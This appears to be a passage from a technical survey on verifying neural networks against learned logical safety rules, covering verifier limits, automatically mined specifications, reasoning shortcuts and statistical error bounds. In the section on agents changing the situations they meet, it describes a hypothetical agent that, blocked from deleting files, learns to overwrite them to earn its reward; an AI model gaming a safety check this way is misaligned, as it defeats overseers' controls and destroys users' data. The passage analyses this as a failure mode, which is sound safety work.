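Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ cases. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* notes that verification is NP-complete. Solvers reduce the number of cases by first computing bounds on each ReLU's input. In the example, x − 1 is always between 2 and 4, so the ReLU never outputs zero and the solver can skip that case.

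*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* uses three networks from the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Two recognise handwritten digits and have four or six layers of 256 neurons, and the third classifies small colour photographs and has 2,568 ReLUs. The 2024 benchmarks included versions of Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. The smallest version has 640 hidden neurons. All of these networks are far smaller than those behind language-model agents.

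A verifier can fail on even a tiny network if the input region is large. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* also tested Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data. A leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, failed to settle a single property within ten minutes, even for a version with 24 hidden neurons. The researchers had to use a method that splits the input region into smaller boxes. The property constrained 12 inputs, so halving the range of each input just once gives 4,096 boxes.

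### Turning a learned rule into a query

A verifier cannot read a logic program directly. Someone has to translate each condition in the body of a rule into a constraint on the network's inputs, and the head into a constraint on its output. Suppose a network classifies file actions from three inputs: $d$ is 1 for a deletion, $t$ is 1 for a temporary file, and $s$ is the size in megabytes. It classifies an action as unsafe if its output $g$ is at least 0.5. The rule `unsafe :- deletes, not temporary` then becomes

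$$d = 1,\quad t = 0,\quad 0 \le s \le 1000 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d,t,s) \ge 0.5.$$

The rule does not mention size, so the query has to cover every size up to a limit that the user must choose. A network that had learned to classify actions by size instead would get all four of the original labelled actions right, but the verifier could return the deletion of a small system file as a counterexample.

This query checks only that the network flags everything the rule flags. To check for false alarms, the user needs two more queries, one for actions that are not deletions and one for temporary files, each requiring an output below 0.5.

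Rules about relations take more work to verify. The rule that nobody may approve their own request applies to any person, but an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs. For 50 employees, the user would write 50 queries, one each, and the proofs would not cover anyone hired later.

Verification requires predicates that the user can define over the network's inputs. If the unsafe deletions are those of files without a backup, and no input indicates whether a file has a backup, the user cannot write the rule as a query. A rule that uses the predicate "there is a stop sign ahead" has the same problem when the inputs are pixels.

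### Neural networks as part of the specification

The stop-sign detector in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* supplies such a missing predicate. If $f$ drives the car and $g$ is the detector, known as a specification network, the property is

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

The solver receives the equations for both networks, which share the input x. Supporting such properties required only small changes to Marabou, an existing verifier.

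A specification network can also restrict a proof to realistic inputs. Verifiers often return counterexamples that look like random noise and are of little use to developers. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, usually does so poorly for inputs unlike its training data. Developers can therefore limit the property to inputs that the autoencoder reproduces closely.

The experiments used very small networks. The main test paired an image classifier with a second network trained to detect a single class, and checked whether the classifier agreed whenever the detector found its class. For handwritten digits, both networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons. Marabou found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For traffic signs, the researchers shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and every network passed.

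The researchers suggest that the traffic-sign networks passed because of the low resolution. But the property would also be true for a detector that never reports its sign, since the property's left-hand condition would never hold. Such a proof is therefore informative only alongside a measurement of how often the detector finds real signs.

If both networks miss snow-covered stop signs, the verifier can prove the property even though the car will fail to stop at them. The researchers recommend training the two networks on different data, and preferably with different architectures, to make them less likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply approved specification networks.

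### Specifications mined from data

Several tools produce specifications for verifiers automatically, though not with ILP. One of them, *AutoSpec* (not the system of the same name that repairs agents' safety rules), builds a decision tree from labelled data. The tree repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input so that similar labels end up together. The thresholds leading to each final group define a box, such as "the first input is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second is between 0.3 and 0.7". Each box becomes the input region of one specification. The specification requires the output to be the most common label in the box or, for numerical outputs, to lie within one standard deviation of the box's mean output.

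The researchers tested the specifications on new data from four tasks. Precision is the share of covered data points that meet the output condition, and F1 combines precision with coverage.

| Task | Inputs | Precision | F1 | Best F1 from a simpler automatic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Predicting network throughput | 4 | 71.9% | 83.6% | 87.2% |
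| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | 99.96% | 99.98% | 93.7% |
| Identifying radio beams | 4,096 | 43.2% | 60.4% | 16.7% |

The reported average improvement of 68% over the next best method comes almost entirely from radio beams, where more than half of the covered data points still violated the specifications. A simple grid of equal boxes did better on throughput.

People also wrote specifications for the throughput task. These had an F1 of only 54.2% and covered much less of the data than the tree's specifications, but their precision was 89.6%, compared with 71.9% for the tree's. Precision probably matters more for a requirement than F1 suggests. A network that predicted every throughput value correctly would still violate the tree's specifications on 28% of the covered test points, so a failed verification may be due to an error in the specification.

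*AutoSpec* attaches a statistical guarantee to each specification. If a specification has an accuracy of $\hat\alpha$ on $N$ data points, its true accuracy is at least

$$\hat\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. With 50,000 points and $\delta = 0.05$, the subtraction is only about 0.55 percentage points. However, this measure of accuracy counts every point outside the box as correct. Suppose a box contains 100 of the 50,000 points and its output condition is wrong for 50 of them. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and the certified figure is about 99.35%, although the specification is wrong half the time it applies. This explains how the radio-beam specifications could all pass a test of their guarantees. The bound also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the data, whereas *AutoSpec* uses the same data to build the specification and to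 certify it.

The specifications helped to find faults. The researchers trained a small network, with hidden layers of ten and five neurons, to predict throughput from the last four values, and used a verifier to check it against the specifications. In one counterexample, throughput had risen steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall.

An ILP system could express some requirements that these boxes cannot. Throughput specifications had to list combinations of values, such as "0, 1, 2, 3, then 4", to express the simple idea that a steady rise should continue. With a predicate for "greater than", one clause could cover every steady rise. Marabou and similar verifiers accept linear constraints, so they could check such a clause without first dividing it into boxes.

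### Specifications mined from older algorithms

SpecTRA, the tool in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, uses the conventional algorithms that a network is meant to replace. For example, the network Pensieve chooses one of six bitrates for the next few seconds of video, a job that two older algorithms also do.

1. SpecTRA divides the space of possible inputs into equal cells and keeps those with enough recorded decisions from both algorithms.
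2. It discards any cell in which the two algorithms between them chose all six bitrates, since the cell gives no guidance.
3. It groups neighbouring cells with similar choices and draws the smallest box around each group.
4. The specification for that box permits any bitrate that either algorithm chose in the group.

This took less than 30 seconds and gave 30 specifications for Pensieve. One of them requires the network to choose one of the two lowest bitrates when the player has only 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and the last three downloads were slow. This makes sense because a larger download might leave the viewer with nothing to watch.

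The researchers then checked three sizes of Pensieve.

| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out | Compliance on covered test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The networks complied in nearly all the recorded cases the specifications covered, yet the verifier found counterexamples to most of the specifications. A specification fails if even one input within its ranges violates it, whether or not that input resembles anything that happens in practice. Some of the faults still look serious. With only one chunk of video buffered and a slow previous download, the large network could choose the highest bitrate, where one of the older algorithms would choose the lowest.

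The older algorithms did not always comply either, and one broke the specifications in 13% of the covered test cases. SpecTRA draws boxes that include some inputs outside the original cells, and a cell may not contain every choice an algorithm would make there. The researchers describe the specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, partly because a network that always copied the older algorithms could not improve on them.

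For Aurora, SpecTRA produced a single specification, which requires the network to change its sending rate under certain conditions but allows either an increase or a decrease. The verifier did not finish, and even a proof would have been of little use because it would not have shown whether the network changes the rate in the right direction.

### Specifications mined from the network itself

A verifier usually proves that a digit classifier is robust within a small distance of a given image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports that the 2021 competition's digit benchmarks allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while any two images of the same digit differed by considerably more. Proofs for all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images.

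The proposed alternative defines a region by the states of the network's neurons. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, the method finds the neurons that are active for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, and those that are inactive for at least 99%. These two lists form a neural activation pattern. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.

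Marabou proved that a network with four layers of 256 neurons assigns the label 1 to every possible input that follows the pattern for that digit. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The proof is feasible partly because the pattern fixes the state of many neurons, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. The researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

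The percentage has to balance how many images the pattern covers against whether the proofs work. If the lists include only neurons that behave the same way for every training image, the pattern for 1 covers 1,124 test images but is too loose for the proofs to work. If they include all neurons that do so for 90% of the images, the pattern covers only 126.

These proofs show only that the network is consistent with itself. If the neurons respond to a badly written 7 as they do to a 1, the image follows the pattern for 1, and the theorem guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a 1. In the test data, 24 of the 10,000 images followed the pattern of a digit other than their label. The patterns also refer to particular neurons, so retraining the network makes them meaningless.

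### Rules extracted from a network

ILP can also describe a trained network in terms that people understand. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) applied ILASP to agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. In one task, a simulated car must cross a junction by speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. The researchers defined predicates such as "another vehicle is in the same lane" and "another vehicle is closer than a given distance". Each recorded decision became an example that required the action the agent took and excluded the other two.

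The learned rules showed that the agent set its speed mainly by its distance from other vehicles crossing the junction, and accelerated only when none was in the way. To measure how well such rules match an agent, Veronese and colleagues calculate an activation rate for each action:

$$\frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules implied it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}.$$

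A high activation rate does not by itself show that the rules are accurate, because the measure ignores cases where the rules recommend an action and the agent does something else. For example, a rule that always recommended accelerating would have a perfect activation rate for that action.

Using these rules as requirements for the same agent would be circular. If the agent drives too close to the car in front, ILASP will learn rules that permit this, and the agent will pass verification. If the agent fails, that may show only that the rules summarise its behaviour imperfectly.

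Extracted rules are still useful because a reviewer can read them, object to the short following distance and change it. A verifier can then check the network against the edited rule if the rule's predicates can be defined over the network's inputs. Developers could also extract rules from one version of a network and check the next version against them to find where the new version behaves differently. Someone would still have to decide whether each change was an improvement.

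*Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks* (Finzel, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a comparison that avoids the circularity. The task is to decide whether a picture of simple shapes is symmetrical. An explanation tool gives each part of the picture a relevance score, which estimates how much that part influenced a graph neural network's decision. Aleph then learns rules that separate the more relevant parts from the less relevant ones. A typical rule might be that two objects are at the same height. The researchers plan to learn a second set of rules from the scores that people would expect, and compare the two sets. If the network relied on colour, for example, colour would appear only in the rules learned from the network's scores.

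Finzel and colleagues carried out only the human half of this comparison. They generated the relevance scores from their own assumptions about what should matter for symmetry rather than from a trained network. The experiment can therefore show whether Aleph recovers sensible rules from such scores, but not what a real graph network has learned.

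## When the network's symbols do not mean what the rules assume

Grounding is the mapping from raw data to the truth values of the predicates in a rule. For `unsafe :- deletes, not temporary`, a short program can recognise a deletion, but "temporary" might mean a file in a certain folder or a file that another program can recreate. For a rule about pedestrians, a neural network has to do the grounding from camera images. If the grounding is wrong, a car can hit a pedestrian even though it obeys a correct rule.

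Some grounding errors are isolated mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian in fog, and developers can measure them because they lower accuracy. But a network can also consistently attach the wrong meaning to a predicate, and the system can still give the right final label every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and label accuracy does not reveal it.

### Learning rules from a network that makes mistakes

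Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, studied what scattered errors do to learned rules. In their system, a network already trained to recognise the concepts classifies each image, and ILASP or FastLAS learns rules from these classifications and the final labels. The penalty for leaving an example uncovered depends on the network's confidence $c_i$ in each image $i$ of the example:

$$\lfloor 100 \times \min_i c_i \rfloor + 1.$$

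In one task, four players each play a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. If the network is 95%, 92%, 80% and 94% confident about the four cards, the penalty is 81, based on the lowest confidence. Using the lowest makes sense because one misread card can change the winner.

The researchers then replaced a growing share of the images with ones unlike the training images. On a Captain America deck, an ordinary network identified only 7% of cards correctly, yet it was at least 95% confident in 96% of its answers. A second network, designed to express uncertainty, was about as inaccurate but was that confident in only 10% of its answers.

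The learned rules held up much better than the networks did.

| Task | Change to the images | Share of changed images at which the rules got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Other decks | Above 90% |
| Validity of 4-by-4 Sudoku grids | Digits rotated by 90° | About 80% |
| Validity of 9-by-9 Sudoku grids | Digits rotated by 90° | About 95% |
| Crop yield | Altered colours | About 90% |
| Types of indoor scene | Blurred, recoloured and turned upside down | Above 50% |

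The accuracy of the card rules fell to around 40% when nearly all the images came from the hardest deck. Accuracy held up until the share of these images was high, partly because misread cards often leave the winner unchanged, so the example remains usable. Correct examples also all support the same rule, while scattered mistakes tend to support different ones.

The confidence weights helped only in some cases. They improved the Sudoku rules with both networks. In the card game, they made no difference with the ordinary network, whose confidence was high even when its predictions were wrong, and they helped the second network mainly with the hardest deck. The second network could also be underconfident. On unaltered crop photographs, it was 83% accurate, but 58% of its predictions had a confidence below 25%.

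These results come from testing the rules on correct symbols. When Cunnington and colleagues ran the whole system on altered cards, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of altered images, because the network had to recognise the cards before the rules could apply. Even small error rates add up when a rule depends on many classifications. The two networks were 99.27% and 98.61% accurate on single unrotated digits. If errors are independent, they would read all 81 digits of a full 9-by-9 Sudoku grid correctly only 55% and 32% of the time, respectively.

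### Right answers from wrong concepts

The networks in *FFNSL* learned their concepts from labelled images. Many other systems, including NSIL, train the network only on the final labels, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can then learn any concepts that produce the right final labels.

Suppose each example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The rule is given and correct, but the network has learned to classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

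| True digits | Correct label | Network's reading | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every digit but still gets every label right. More data cannot help, since the table already covers every case. Changing the training method makes little difference either. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the semantic loss, fuzzy logic and several other methods all allow the same misreadings.

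Their main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees either one will always stop correctly. If the car's makers care only about when it stops, the confusion is harmless. But if they reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians during emergencies. Even in the original car, the explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be wrong, because it would cite a red light that isn't there.

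Formal verification that relies on a specification network has the same weakness, since a proof about pedestrians covers whatever that network reports as one.

### When the rule is learned as well

The AND function instead gives the label 1 only if both digits are 1. If this rule is fixed, the swapped network gets two of the four cases wrong, so training will correct it. If the system also learns the rule, it can keep the swapped network and learn that the label is 1 when the network reads neither digit as 1.

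| True digits | Correct label | Swapped reading | Fixed rule: both are 1 | Learned rule: neither is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The concepts and the rule are now both wrong, but the accuracy is perfect, which makes this a joint reasoning shortcut. A preference for short programs does not prevent it, because the correct and incorrect rules are the same length, each with a head and two conditions.

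A wrong reading of the symbols is harder to rule out when the rule is learned, because it can give the right labels under any rule in the hypothesis space rather than under one fixed rule. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names of the ten digits. If the learner may list a separate answer for every pair of digits, each assignment has a program that produces the correct sums. Restricting the learner to a few arithmetic operations removes most of these programs, so a narrow language bias gives some protection against wrong readings.

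Joint shortcuts also make editing the learned rules risky. Suppose a network has learned to report "temporary" only for permanent files, and the learner returns `unsafe :- deletes, temporary`. The two errors cancel out. A reviewer would see that the rule is backwards and insert a `not`. The system would then allow deleting permanent files and forbid deleting temporary ones. To repair the system safely, someone has to test the network's concepts before changing the rule.

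### Checking a task before training

It is possible to count the shortcuts in a small task when the rule is known. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the combination the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived the number of shortcuts in which the network always reads the same concepts in the same way:

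$$\big|\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}\}\big| - 1.$$

The subtraction removes the correct reading, leaving the number of wrong readings, or shortcuts. This number depends on which readings the network can learn. For XOR, a network that sees both images at once can map each of the four digit pairs to either of the two pairs with the same label, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings, 15 of them wrong. If the network reads each image separately, the only wrong reading swaps 0 and 1. For AND, a network that sees both images at once has 26 shortcuts, while one that reads them separately has none.

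Eliminating all shortcuts can make the concepts safe, though reducing their number does not always do so. The survey by Marconato and colleagues includes a theorem that, with no shortcuts, any model that fits the labels as well as possible with unlimited data has the correct concepts. The theorem requires that the input determine the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The training method must also give less certain answers when the network is uncertain between readings with different labels, as the semantic loss does. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, credit Bortolotti and others with a similar result for joint shortcuts, where the count must also cover learned rules.

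To find shortcuts, Takemura and colleagues write the task's constraints as an answer set program, exclude the intended meaning of the network's outputs, and use a solver to search for any other meaning that fits. In one task, a network reads the digits 0 to 4, and the training data contain only the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. These sums force the correct reading of 0 and 1. But the network could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 respectively and still get the right sums, because 3+2 is 5 and 3+3 is 6. It could also read them as 4, 1 and 2. Requiring a different meaning for each output rules out both alternatives.

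For constraints to fix what each symbol means, they must prevent any two concepts from trading places. This is quick to check, but it is not enough. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require the second output to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. No two values can trade places without breaking the constraints, but all three can shift together, to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1.

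The researchers applied their method to eight benchmark tasks. They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the correct meaning of one output at a time, which amounts to labelling one concept. They chose each output either at random or from those whose meaning was wrong in a detected shortcut.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if every output has a different meaning | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
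|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math, digit arithmetic | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, digit arithmetic | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky, patterns of shapes | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR, visual logic | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA, driving | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
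| SDD-OIA, driving | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Failed |

The solver took at most about half a second per task, but it stopped at 10,000 alternatives. For the last four tasks, the researchers used only two to eight made-up samples, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts. On CLE4EVR, only the random choice worked, and on BDD-OIA, only the choice based on a shortcut's mistakes did. Neither worked on SDD-OIA. The researchers attribute this to weak constraints, which leave so many alternatives that fixing one output removes too few of them. But fixing all 21 outputs should leave only the intended meaning, so the experiment's setup may have caused the failure.

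Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every task. The check is still convenient for a program learned by ILASP, because the program is already in the solver's language. However, a finding of no shortcuts applies only to that program. If the system keeps learning rules while the network trains, each new program needs its own check.

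### Remedies and their costs

Labelling some concepts is the most direct remedy. In the XOR task, one correctly labelled 0 is enough to expose the swap. Takemura and colleagues show that choosing carefully which outputs to label can greatly reduce the labelling needed. In a task with four outputs and eight possible meanings, two labels identified the right meaning. Their method selects the output on which the remaining possible meanings differ most, but in the worst case it needs a label for every output that is in doubt.

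Labelling only some concepts can leave the network free to get the others wrong. Suppose people label every red light for the driving network but no pedestrians. The network has to detect pedestrians at a green light to stop correctly, but it can ignore them at a red light without making any mistake, because the car stops anyway. The ambulance with the emergency rule would then drive through a red light while someone was crossing. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of concept labels and of another remedy, reconstruction.

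Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts the first network outputs. If the first network gives pedestrians and red lights the same concept, the second lacks the information to redraw them correctly, and the resulting error trains the first to separate the two. But reconstruction does not correct swapped concepts. If the first network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, no information is lost, and the second learns to draw a 0 when it receives a 1. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

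Training the same network on several tasks can break such a symmetry. A network that swaps 0 and 1 satisfies the XOR rule but not the AND rule, so a network that reads each image separately must read the digits correctly to satisfy both. The second task needs its own labelled data and a rule that someone already knows. If the system learns both rules, the swap is still possible, because the system can learn "neither digit is 1" instead of AND.

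Uncertainty estimates can help people detect a shortcut, but they don't remove it. For XOR, if the true digits are 0 and 1, a model with accurate uncertainty would give the correct reading (0,1) and the swapped reading (1,0) a probability of 0.5 each, and the label 1 a probability of 1. A network that treats the digits as independent cannot represent this. If it gives each digit a 0.5 chance of being 1, it gives the label 1 a probability of only 0.5. Training on the labels therefore pushes such a network towards one reading, which may be the wrong one. Takemura and colleagues cite work by van Krieken and others on this problem. Another approach is to train several networks and compare them. If some learn the correct reading and others the swapped one, their disagreement shows which concepts need labels. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and it fails if all the networks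 learn the same shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues analysed several remedies in 2023 and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. The later survey still lists finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling as an open problem. For a safety specification, labelling the few concepts that the rules use seems to give the most benefit for the effort. For example, a rule about pedestrians and red lights needs labels for only those two concepts, however many images the network trains on.

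### Predicates learned from images

Two systems from 2026 learn predicates from images and differ in how much human input they use. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from safety rules written by experts, because they hold that the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe. People label whether each scene satisfies each relevant rule. An existing vision model finds the objects, and a small network estimates the probability that predicates such as "the cup is fragile" and "the cup is near the edge of the table" are true. The system multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions, compares the result with the label and adjusts the network.

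This avoids labelling every predicate in every scene, but the network may learn shortcuts. It could label every cup "fragile" and apply "near the edge" only to fragile cups near the edge. Multiplying the two would still give the right answer. Ye and colleagues describe their predicates as only softly grounded in human concepts. They also collected a set of real robot scenes, with annotations linking the robot's observations to the safety rules, and report that the predicates carry over to new tasks that share the same safety concepts. Transfer is a useful test because a predicate with the wrong meaning often fails when used in a different rule. In the example, a rule against placing any cup near the edge would expose the error.

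Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, give their system much less information. They withhold labels for the objects in the images, and the system learns the rules and can also invent the predicates. It groups similar objects into clusters, and each variable in a rule stands for one cluster. When the data define no relations between objects, the learned rules contain unnamed placeholders. The system collects the images that fit each placeholder, and a language model that can process images proposes a name for it.

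The name makes the rule readable but does not change when the placeholder applies. If every pair of objects in the collected images has both the same shape and the same colour, the language model could reasonably choose "same shape" even though the placeholder responds to colour. A reviewer would then approve a rule about shape that the system applies to colour. The name is a guess that should be tested on new images, including pairs that match in shape but not in colour.

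A similar test works for any learned predicate, and it can be small. If a predicate is wrong in 10% of cases, 29 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images have a 95% chance of including at least one that the predicate gets wrong. Random images may still miss a shortcut if the concepts it confuses usually occur together. To check whether the "red light" predicate detects red lights, the test has to include images of pedestrians crossing where there is no red light.

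## What the whole pipeline can guarantee

A predicate that passes a test on new images is only one part of a safe system. The statement "the system is safe" combines three narrower claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Best available evidence | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rules capture what people wanted. | Statistics on labelled examples, and human review | The agent meets situations unlike the examples, or reviewers overlook a fault. |
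| The system reads the predicates correctly. | Error rates measured on labelled data | Conditions change, or a network has learned a reasoning shortcut. |
| The network, or the program that checks its actions, obeys the rules. | Proof | The proof does not cover the inputs that occur, or something bypasses the check. |

Nobody can prove that learned rules match what people wanted, because a proof would need a formal statement of what they wanted, and anyone who had one would not need to learn the rules. Predicates such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" have the same problem, because they lack a formal definition too. But a developer may be able to prove that a short program correctly evaluates a predicate such as "this command deletes a file", because its meaning depends on the computer's own operations.

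### How many examples a rule needs

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what learning algorithms can achieve. Its guarantees typically state that a learner will reach a given level of performance with at least a given probability, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explain. One simple bound applies to a learner that returns a rule fitting all of $m$ independent examples. If the learner can choose among $|H|$ rules, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule it returns misjudges at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, provided that

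$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

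Suppose the learner returns a single rule that can require, forbid or omit each of 20 predicates. There are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound requires about 2,500 examples. With 291 examples, it guarantees only that $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.086, or roughly one mistake in 12 cases. These figures illustrate the formula and do not assess any system.

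The number of examples depends heavily on what the learner may return.

| What the learner may return | Examples needed for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|
| One rule about 10 predicates | 1,400 |
| One rule about 20 predicates | 2,500 |
| Up to five rules about 20 predicates | 11,300 |
| One rule about 20 predicates that may get some examples wrong | 125,000 |

The bound in the last row has $2\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ now limits how much worse the rule does on new cases than on the examples. Learners that tolerate noise, such as ILASP with finite penalties, need this weaker bound.

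These figures are worst-case bounds, and a learner will often do better. A developer can avoid the dependence on $|H|$ by fixing the rules before testing them on fresh cases. If the rules judge 300 out of 300 correctly, their error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Both methods measure only agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

### When the agent changes the situations it meets

The bound holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. An agent can break this condition by responding to the rules. Suppose an agent earns a reward for freeing disk space, and a run-time check blocks actions that match `deletes, not temporary`. The agent could instead overwrite a file with an empty one, which also destroys the file's contents, but the rule does not mention overwriting.

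If people collected the examples when only one action in 5,000 was a harmful overwrite, a sample of 2,500 would probably contain none. The rule's error rate would be 0.02%, well within the bound. But once the check blocks deletions, the agent may learn to overwrite files instead. If overwrites grow to a fifth of its actions, the same rule is wrong 20% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so when a system optimises against it.

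Other people can change the situations too. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. They add that this may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Even without that change, the conclusion is rather generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles.

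The examples may also depend on one another. Consecutive actions in one session tend to be similar, so 2,500 actions from 50 sessions contain less information than 2,500 unrelated actions.

### Rare disasters

An error rate counts every mistake equally, however harmful. Suppose one action in 100,000 would erase a company's only backup. A rule that permits every such action could still be right in 99.999% of cases. For the rule with 20 predicates, the bound would require about 2.5 million examples to guarantee an error rate below one in 100,000.

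Developers therefore need other evidence about rare disasters. If they already know of a disaster, they can write a constraint against it by hand and test it on constructed cases. They can also analyse how the system's parts might fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a safety engineering technique that calculates a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two pedestrian detectors each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases.

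Independence is hard to establish, though. If one in ten of the first detector's failures has a cause that also makes the second fail, such as fog, they fail together at least once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose an agent carries out tasks in separate episodes, and a proof shows that it always obeys its rules. The rules are wrong in at most 1% of episodes. Each episode also involves ten readings of predicates, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. A failure requires at least one of these errors, so its probability is at most

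$$0.01 + 10 \times 0.02 = 0.21.$$

The proof of compliance therefore still allows a failure in about one episode in five. This figure is the sum of the error probabilities, and it is valid even if the errors are related. If they were independent, the probability of at least one error would be 0.19, which is close to the sum.

The true failure rate may be much lower, because many misreadings do not change the decision. In the card game, for example, a misread card often left the winner unchanged. But a developer who wants to rely on a lower rate has to measure it by testing the whole system.

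In this example, more labelled data for the predicates would help far more than better rules. Halving the rules' error rate lowers the bound only from 0.21 to 0.205, whereas halving the error rate of the readings lowers it to 0.11. If nobody has proved that the network complies with its rules, the bound needs a third term, the probability that the network breaks them.

### Whether people can review the rules

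Reviewers might catch faults that statistics miss, such as a dangerous exception for a situation that no example covers. Cropper and Dumančić say that logic programs are readable because logic is similar to natural language. In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a more demanding standard than readability. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the examples alone. ILP systems are strong learners by design, but only experiments with people can show whether they are ultra-strong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise holds that explanations should be tested by whether people can use them correctly.

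Muggleton and colleagues found in 2018 that people's understanding of a learned program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained predicates without meaningful names. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) showed that explanations of learned rules can do harm. The experiment taught people a game that had the same structure as noughts and crosses but looked different. An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Half of 58 participants saw these rules explained in words and pictures during training, and the other half saw only which moves were correct.

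| Positions that the player can win in | Clauses in the learned rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No observed benefit |
| Two moves | 2 | Better play than in the other group (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Worse play than before training (p = 0.005) |

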